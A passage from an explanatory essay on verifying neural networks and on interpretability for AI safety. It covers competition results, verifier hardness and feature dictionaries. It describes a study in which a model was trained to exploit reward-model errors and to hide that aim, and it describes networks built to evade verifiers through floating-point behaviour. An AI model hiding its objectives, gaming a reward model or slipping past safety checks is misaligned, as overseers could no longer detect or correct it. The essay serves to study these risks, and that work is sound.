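This is 0 or less whenever d is at least 0.5. The network therefore violates its requirement wherever s − d is at least 0.2 and d is at least 0.5. These inputs form a triangle that covers about 14% of the region where the vehicle must brake, and speed 1 with distance 0.7 lies inside it. Together, the two cases identify every input at which the network fails to brake when it should, and prove that it brakes at all other inputs in that region.

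Suppose the development team retrains the network and gets y = h1 − 0.1 × h2. Intervals are now enough, because y is at least 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.12 over the same region. This one calculation shows that the new network brakes for all of the infinitely many inputs to which the requirement applies.

With 300 neurons, splitting on each one could produce up to 2^300 cases, one for each activation pattern, which is too many to check individually. Two things usually reduce the number. First, many neurons are stable, meaning that the bounds show them to be always on or always off in the region of interest, as h1 was here, so the verifier doesn't need to split on them. Second, the verifier can stop splitting a case as soon as its bounds prove the property. A case closed after ten splits can cover as many as 2^290 patterns.

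A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Bounds alone can be sound, but they aren't complete. Branch and bound can be both, but it may take too long.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs different tools on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding an input that violates it in 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. It adjusts the slopes of the bounds to make them as tight as possible.

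Its success varied a great deal with the type of problem:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten requirements on the turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions at every state in a bounded space | 12 of 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 of 18 |
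| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |

Katz and colleagues studied the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. Some of the verification problems on them originally took days to solve, and attempts at others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of under two minutes per problem.

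The difficulty of a proof depends on how many neurons can switch as well as on the network's size. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the problems about it. One reason is that some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons little room to switch. The Relusplitter benchmark shows the effect of switching directly by rewriting a network so that its outputs stay the same but more neurons can switch, which makes the property harder to prove.

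Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of how much splitting a problem into cases contributes. SuperSimple searches for violating inputs and applies linear bounds, but never splits. It completed 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Splitting may not explain the whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card.

The people who propose the problems choose them to fit the time limits and sometimes remove the easy ones, so the 94% does not estimate how often verification succeeds in practice. One proposer ran a less selective test while preparing a benchmark, using α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All six classifiers had been trained to be easy to verify. About 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer, and the share was 14% for the worst network.

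The organisers also recorded errors for eight of the 13 tools, either wrong answers or violations reported without a valid example. One late bug caused 955 of these errors, but a tool that finished fourth had 94, and the winner had one. A verifier's report of safety is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that somebody has checked. Engineers can reduce the risk by running several tools on the same problem, and the organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

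### Transformers and language models

Unlike the networks above, language models use a design called a transformer. Its distinctive component is the attention head, which sets how much each piece of text, or token, draws on the others. For each pair of tokens, the head computes a list of numbers from one token (the query) and a list from the other (the key), then multiplies the two lists to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Both lists depend on the input, so an attention head multiplies variables by variables, which is the operation that the decision diagrams for TCAS II could not handle.

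*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that this multiplication is the source of the difficulty. A computer can find the worst case efficiently if the query is fixed, but if the query can vary too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Approximating the worst case is also hard once the scores can move by more than a small amount.

Ataei also developed a method for bounding how far the output of a single head can move in a chosen direction when its inputs change slightly. He applied it to every head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. His bounds were tighter than the usual linear ones on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. This is progress on a component that verifiers handle badly, but the text a model produces depends on all its heads and layers together.

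Bounds for single blocks of a model can be combined, but they may become very loose. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces blocks of a transformer with simplified versions and bounds the total error that results. If block i introduces an error of at most εi, and each later block j can magnify an error by at most a factor Lj, then

total error ≤ the sum over all blocks i of (εi × the product of Lj for all later blocks j)

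If each of 20 later blocks could double an error, an error in the first block could grow about a millionfold. The formula has a computer-checked proof, but for real models the errors entered into it are measured on sample inputs. *BlockCert* states that it gives no formal guarantee covering all inputs to a real language model.

One set of problems in the competition concerns two small language classifiers of about 4,000 parameters. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers for the classifier to read. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing all their lists of numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools proved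 this for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662. A violation may not affect any user, because the point where it occurs may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proofs don't cover any rewordings that fall outside the box, and nobody verified the language model that produces the numbers.

The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers because their proposers shrank them to make them easier to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the benchmark's 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but this is hard to trust. The proposers had removed most of the images with known violations, so the benchmark contained little that could expose a false proof, and ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks were scored as incorrect.

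*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a weaker guarantee, which bounds the probability that a language model produces an unsafe output instead of proving that it never will. It notes that most earlier certification of transformers concerned robustness to small changes in the input.

### How hard verification can get

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. We can show that it is at least NP-hard by building a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. The formula joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins three statements with OR, like the gates of a fault tree.

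Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "a or b or not c" is false only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. A single neuron can detect this:

ReLU(c − a − b)

A ReLU neuron can check one clause of a 3-SAT formula by outputting 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. With one such neuron for each clause, the formula is true if all of them output 0. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 for each input x excludes these values, because the expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can decide whether some input makes all these outputs 0 can therefore solve 3-SAT. A fast method for every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

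NP-completeness describes the worst case. Edoardo Manino built 100 networks from random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables to test verifiers on problems with known answers. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them. A network trained to brake a vehicle might be much easier to verify than one constructed to be hard, or someone who understands the network might find a short proof that a general-purpose search would miss.

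Researchers used to have a stronger reason for pessimism, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Any result that used the hypothesis to show that exact verification must take exponential time is now unsupported.

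The NP-completeness result still holds after the refutation, because its proof never used the hypothesis. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. The refutation also does not automatically give engineers a faster verifier. They could translate a network into a 3-SAT formula and use the new algorithm, but the formula would be much larger than the network, which might cancel out the gain.

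### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. The computer in the vehicle rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1.

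Rounding can change whether the vehicle brakes, even in the braking network. At speed 0.9 and distance 0.5, exact arithmetic gives y = 0, so the vehicle doesn't brake. A 64-bit program that adds s and d before subtracting 1 gets about 0.0000000000000001 instead, so the vehicle brakes. If the program subtracts 1 from d first, it gets 0 and the vehicle doesn't brake.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find inputs that broke the guarantees of two verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations of the computer they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. An attacker could design such a network to classify images correctly in exact arithmetic and wrongly on the customer's hardware. All the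 verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A more precise verifier would not help, because it would still check the ideal network instead of the one in use.

This objection has good replies, although none is complete. The retrained braking network has y of at least 0.12 wherever it must brake. With weights this small, rounding errors are around 10^−16, too small to make y negative there. A developer who proves a property with a comfortable margin and also bounds the rounding error can be confident that the property holds on a real computer. The bound is needed because an attacker can get around a margin by hiding very large numbers in the network, as in the example with 2^53.

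Developers can also control the hardware. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the rounded result if the verifier knows the relevant order of operations. On a graphics card that runs many operations in parallel, the order may vary between runs, but a vehicle's computer could use a fixed order. Developers could also use fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a known limit on rounding error. Szász and colleagues accept that this would allow sound verification of the network in use. For a company that trains its own network, the objection mostly requires extra engineering. It is much more serious for a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust.

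The competition's organisers face the same issue. Since 2026, they have counted an input as a confirmed violation only if it breaks the property, with no margin of error, when they run the network in one fixed software environment. If the input falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the result can't be used to penalise another tool for reporting a proof.

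### Proofs about small neighbourhoods

Most of the image properties in the competition are local robustness properties. The verifier takes one image and proves that the label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than a small amount. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values. If each can go up or down by one brightness level or stay the same, one proof covers up to 3^3072 variants, or about 10^1465, out of about 10^7398 possible images of that size. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, a second one taken half a second later would almost certainly fall outside the region the proof covers.

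Proofs about a large random sample of images let engineers estimate how a network will perform on other images from the same source. This matters because they care about pedestrians in general, not just a few hundred chosen photographs. One of the classifiers trained to be easy to verify was right on 83.5% of 10,000 test images. For 66% of the 10,000, α,β-CROWN proved that it was right and would stay right if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A manufacturer may find 66% too low, and training a network to withstand larger changes reduces accuracy further. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, was right on only 57% of the unaltered images.

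Verifiers can prove more than local robustness. The braking example covers every combination of speed and distance at which the requirement applies, and the competition's safety certificate problems cover every state in a bounded space. These problems come from control tasks described by two to six numbers, with a model of how the system moves built into the network. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 and found violations in the other six. Such broad proofs are feasible when there are few inputs and somebody can state exactly what the network must do. The second condition is hard to meet even for ACAS Xu, whose ten properties aren't a full specification.

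A camera image has too many pixels for this, and nobody can define exactly which images contain a pedestrian. One workaround is to put an image-generating network in front of the network being checked. In another group of problems in the competition, the generator takes five numbers, the distance to a vehicle ahead and four that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. The network being checked estimates the distance from that image. Verifiers treat the pair as one large network with five inputs and try to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and finding violations in 12, and the largest network had 68 million parameters. Each proof covers only small ranges of the five numbers, so many would be needed to cover every distance. The proofs would also apply only to images the generator can produce,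 and engineers would have to check separately how closely those resemble real camera images.

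## The view that a network has meaningful parts that can be found and listed

Nobody can define a pedestrian precisely enough for a verifier. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, hope to use what the network has learned instead of a written definition. If some part of the network reliably represents "pedestrian ahead", engineers could find that part and check how the rest of the network uses it.

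The most ambitious plan of this kind, which some researchers call enumerative safety, is to list everything a network represents and check the whole list. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the reasoning in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call the listed items features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as the colour red, a dog's snout or a particular famous person. They want to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, which tests can't establish. A complete list would allow claims about every feature, much as a verifier's bounds allow claims about every input. It would also help with dangers nobody had thought of, because the unexpected features would be on the list too.

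Claims about a model's features would have to be fairly subtle. "This model has no feature for deception" is probably false of any capable model, since a model can hardly follow a spy novel without representing deception. Elhage and colleagues instead suggest claiming, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together carry out a task. An analyst would therefore need to know how features connect, as well as what they are.

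The plan is attractive because a list of features, like a list of neurons, would be far shorter than a list of their combinations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) see no way to "understand, search or enumerate such a space" of combinations unless it splits into independent components that people can understand one at a time. Independence is also the first of the four assumptions that Leveson and Thomas say often fail for modern systems, so the plan depends on a network's components being more independent than those of an aircraft.

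Neurons are the obvious parts to list. Some neurons in image models respond to one recognisable thing, but Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An analyst could easily list this neuron but would struggle to say what it is for.

### Five features in two numbers

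The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share.

Suppose a network can keep only two numbers about a picture, but the picture might contain any of five things: a horse, a tram, a snowplough, a fallen tree or a wheelchair. These numbers are the coordinates of a point on a flat sheet. The network can give each thing an arrow of length 1 starting from the centre, with neighbouring arrows 72 degrees apart in the order listed. If the picture contains only a horse, the point is at the tip of the horse arrow. If it contains two things, the point is at the sum of their arrows.

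To read a feature back, a later layer measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow, subtracts 0.31 and applies ReLU. With only a horse in the picture, the point lies 1 along the horse arrow, 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows and −0.81 along the other two. The subtraction removes the false signals from the neighbours:

| In the picture | Horse | Tram | Snowplough | Fallen tree | Wheelchair |
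|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse and tram | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse and snowplough | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A picture containing both a horse and a snowplough registers as a tram. If each thing appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about one picture in 1,000, and half the possible pairs cause this kind of mistake. The network therefore makes an error in roughly one picture in 2,000, but it can represent five things in the space for two. That is an excellent trade-off for average performance, though a safety engineer may like it less because the errors fall on unusual combinations.

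Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on made-up data and found that they can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. One network had two internal dimensions for five features. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare enough, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles to each other. Networks can also compute with features stored this way. Calculating the absolute value of a number normally takes two neurons, so 40 neurons should be enough for 20 numbers, but when the inputs were rare, a network with 40 neurons handled more than 40 numbers.

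Each of the two numbers in the example looks polysemantic by itself. The first coordinate is 1 for a horse, 0.31 for a tram or a wheelchair, and −0.81 for the other two, and these values make sense only once someone has found the arrows.

### Finding the arrows with a sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues spent a long time trying to avoid superposition by training networks in which very few neurons are active at once, and concluded that this doesn't work for language models. Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's word correctly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss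 is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition.

The alternative is to leave the network alone and look for the arrows afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, or dictionary. If x is the list of activations at some layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

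x ≈ b + f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + … + fn × dn

Each d is a direction, the equivalent of one arrow. Each f says how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. The autoencoder computes every f with a weighted sum and a ReLU, so none is negative and most can be exactly zero. Training adjusts the directions and the weights to minimise

(squared error of the approximation) + λ × (f1 + f2 + … + fn)

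The first term favours accuracy and the second favours using few features, with λ setting the balance. The second term is needed because a long list of features allows many descriptions of the same activations. In the example, the tip of the horse arrow can be described with no error as either 1 horse or 1.62 trams plus 1.62 wheelchairs. The penalty is λ × 1 for the horse and λ × 3.24 for the trams and wheelchairs, so the autoencoder uses the horse.

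The autoencoder learns the directions without being given them or their meanings. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations from a layer of 512 neurons. They then interpreted each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature responds to Arabic script, although no single neuron does. The researchers also required a feature's effects to match its interpretation. A feature for Arabic script should make the model more likely to produce Arabic text next, and changing the feature by hand should change the output accordingly. When the interpretation fits both the texts and the effects, an analyst knows when the feature acts and what its action does, which is roughly what FMEA requires for a part.

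Anthropic and OpenAI soon applied the method to commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. About 65% of the features never switched on in a large sample of text, leaving about 12 million that did. At a minute each, a person would need more than a century of working days to read them all, but language models can write the descriptions, so the length of the list is not the main obstacle.

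### What the dictionaries leave out

The Claude dictionary accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% undescribed. An FMEA that left out that much of a machine would give little assurance of its safety.

Some of the missing part may be harmless noise. One way to find out is to replace the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's version and see how well the model still predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI did this to one layer of GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million features, the model performed as if it had received only 10% of its training compute. The last 90% of training improves predictions only slightly. In the paper's own small model, going back to about 12% of the training compute raises the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. But companies pay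 for that last 90% because it gives the model abilities it would otherwise lack, and a hazard analysis ought to cover those abilities.

The gaps are worst for rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They expected that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion words. This is a problem for enumerative safety, which is supposed to reveal dangers nobody has seen, because dictionaries pick up common features first and a dangerous behaviour might appear only in very unusual conditions.

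### Following one answer through the network

A dictionary for one layer also doesn't show how features at different layers work together. Anthropic researchers addressed this in 2025 with attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches a particular answer. They replaced the model's layers of neurons with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it imitates the layer's computation as well as representing its activations.

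The graph for one prompt has a node for each active feature and an arrow wherever one feature raises or lowers another. The researchers keep the model's attention weights as they were for that prompt, so a feature's effect on the next is its own activation times a fixed number, and the effects add up. Extra nodes stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

In the best-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the graph shows a real intermediate step.

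Such a graph would be very useful to an engineer tracing why a vehicle failed to brake for a pedestrian, because it might show whether the network registered the person at all, which STPA leaves open. But each graph describes only one prompt, and the researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't explain how the model computed its attention patterns, because the method takes those patterns as given.

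### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues think part of the problem comes from building a second network, so they split up the original network's weights instead. A transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it imitates, and even a good imitation doesn't show which of the original weights performed the computation.

Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent looks for one pattern in its input and produces one pattern of output:

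W ≈ u1 v1ᵀ + u2 v2ᵀ + … + uC vCᵀ

Here v is the pattern that a subcomponent reads and u is the pattern it writes. There are endless ways to split a matrix into such subcomponents. The method looks for a split in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible, and removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output.

The four weights in the braking network's hidden layer can be split by neuron or by input. Splitting by neuron gives one piece that computes s − d and another that computes s + d. At speed 0.6 and distance 0.2, the second neuron is off, and removing any fraction of the second piece leaves it off, so only the first piece matters. Splitting by input gives one piece for everything that depends on speed and another for everything that depends on distance. Removing either of these changes the output, so both matter. The method selects the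 first split, which is also the one that makes the network understandable.

The words "in any combination" are needed because the effects of two pieces can cancel. Suppose one piece raises the output by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so someone who tested only that case would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Removing just one changes the output by 3, which shows that the network does use it.

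In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) checked combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces by removing random fractions of them. They recovered the correct mechanisms in toy networks where these were already known, but had not yet tried a full language model. The 2026 version adds an adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging fractions to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed for, the model used about 10,000, with an average of 205 for each word or word fragment.

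Many of these pieces are easy to describe. For example, one acts on the word "it" and another on forms of "to be", and together they make the model attend from the verb back to the "it" in phrases such as "it is". Most of the pieces in the attention layers spread across several heads, so a list of heads would split single mechanisms between several rows. The researchers also used what they had learned to rewrite by hand the weights that the model uses to predict emotions. This is a demanding test, because an engineer who understands a part should be able to change it and predict the result.

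The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important pieces left in place, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8% to 12% of its training. The adversary does more damage. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence between the predictions of the reduced model and the original (0 when they are identical) was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Pieces marked as unimportant can therefore still matter a great deal in some combinations, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable. The model is also tiny, less than a twentieth the size of GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019.

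### Training networks that come apart more easily

Bricken and colleagues gave up on making activations sparse. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried making the weights sparse instead, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest. A neuron with few connections can't take part in many different computations at once, so it should be easier to work out what it does.

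One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same mark that opened it, single or double. In the sparse model, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The model still did the task when the researchers deleted everything outside this circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

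For hazard analysis this is the most natural approach, because engineers usually prefer to design a machine so that people can inspect it. But Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of the same ability, and they didn't know how to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. No company will build its main product this way while it takes that much more computing. A small network with one safety-critical job is a more realistic candidate, since its developers may be able to accept the extra computing.

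### Whether there is a single right list

All of this assumes that there is something definite to find. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned this assumption in a 2024 essay, *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepts the weaker claim that networks represent some properties as directions, for which there is plenty of evidence. The strong feature hypothesis is that features are the network's basic units, so that everything it computes consists of operations on them. Enumerative safety needs something close to the strong hypothesis, but researchers often defend enumerative safety with evidence for the weaker claim.

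Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. Anyone who plays against it can see the tendency, but the program contains no rule about queens. The tendency results from many calculations about other things. Similarly, the braking network ignores distant obstacles without containing any rule to do so. If a model's tendency to deceive arose the same way, an analyst could read a complete list of the model's features and not find it.

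A defender can reply that the habit must still follow from the parts and their connections, because nothing else is there. That is true, but somebody then has to work out what the parts do together, and the list was supposed to spare analysts most of that work. (Researchers have tested such combinations by ablation, which means removing parts, and have tried to turn explanations of parts into compact proofs about whole networks.)

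Another reason to doubt this view is that the features found depend on the size of the dictionary. When researchers allow more features, a broad one often splits into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that in the extreme case a transcoder could give every training example its own feature, which would amount to memorising the data. A feature can also be a mixture of others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose trained two on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting point, and the two shared only about 30% of their features.

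Differences between feature dictionaries may not matter for some purposes, but they matter for claims about every feature, because the truth of such claims could depend on which dictionary the analyst trained. An auditor who found no dangerous feature in one dictionary would have no assurance that another contained none.

Decomposing the weights may avoid the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with room for between half and four times as many pieces. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders used almost all the space available. Narrow, made-up pieces fail the test of removing parts in any combination, so nothing in the method favours them. This is the best evidence so far that a network might have one natural list of parts, but it comes from small models, and a steady count doesn't prove that the pieces are the same each time.

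The scores used to judge dictionaries are also less informative than they look. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on untrained language models, whose weights were still random. Common measures of how well people or programs can describe the features gave similar results for these models and for trained ones. This is probably because text has plenty of structure before any network processes it. A random network passes on which word is present, so an autoencoder can find an easily described feature for that word. A high score therefore shows that a feature has a clear description, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can respond by relying on experiments like the one with Texas and California, which a random network would fail. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review further difficulties with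 the method in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Whether neurons were the right parts after all

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges the reason for building dictionaries. He argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames.

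He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. (A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he can't yet explain 2% to 4%. On this view, most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things began by detecting one thing and came to detect others connected to it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

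If he is right, enumerative safety becomes much easier in one respect, because the network comes with a complete list of its neurons. The network computes with these neurons, so the list leaves no unexplained remainder, and researchers would only need to add a description of each one.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 from the same model. The network hasn't changed, so the increase comes from better tools and a different standard for what counts as one meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's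 *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cats and cars do both have V shapes, but an ingenious person can find a common property in a great many collections of pictures.

Predicting a neuron's behaviour on new examples is a better test of a description than fitting old ones, because a description stretched to fit the old examples should do badly on new ones. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model to a second language model, which could distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted values that the second model had guessed from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Other agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything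 in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. These results are hard to explain if the descriptions are just plausible stories, though distinguishing a relevant passage from a random one is fairly easy.

Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things also make more sense when we look at what they do as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

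Most of this evidence concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92% of activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9% on average. The loss could still have risen sharply on a few inputs, and those might be the dangerous ones. Larger models also have more to analyse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word. In one family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

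Nanda's main objection, which applies to every kind of list, is that each entry can be correct while the list omits a dangerous combination. In a deliberately silly example, he suggests that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The concern is the same as with the three heaters on one fuse.

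### An audit with a partial list

An incomplete list of a network's parts can still help people find a specific problem. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by building a model with a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it.

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers as people would. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Researchers wrote fake documents describing 52 supposed errors, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They trained a model on the documents, then trained it to exploit most of these errors. The model also exploited the rest, so it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to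 reveal this aim.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. They knew that it might behave in worrying ways, but not how or why. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it.

One of the successful techniques was a sparse autoencoder, whose features help investigators connect behaviour with training data. A feature that is active while the model behaves oddly may also be active on the training documents that caused the behaviour. For example, an investigator who notices chocolate in a strange recipe can use the feature active there to find a document about reward models. This could work even with an incomplete dictionary of features, as long as it contained one that linked the behaviour to the documents.

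The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was probably something to find, and the fake documents left unusually clear evidence in the training data. Searching that data directly and prompting the model in ways that exposed the problem also contributed, so the experiment doesn't show that the features were necessary. Most importantly, the teams only had to find one planted problem. If a team had found nothing, a partial list of features would not have justified concluding that the model was safe.

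Neurons can serve a similar purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in the retrained models. They also studied models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

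### What the laboratories now aim for

That last finding matches the experience of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which reported early in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler trained detectors at recognising harmful requests. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues said they had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, use whichever method works best, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

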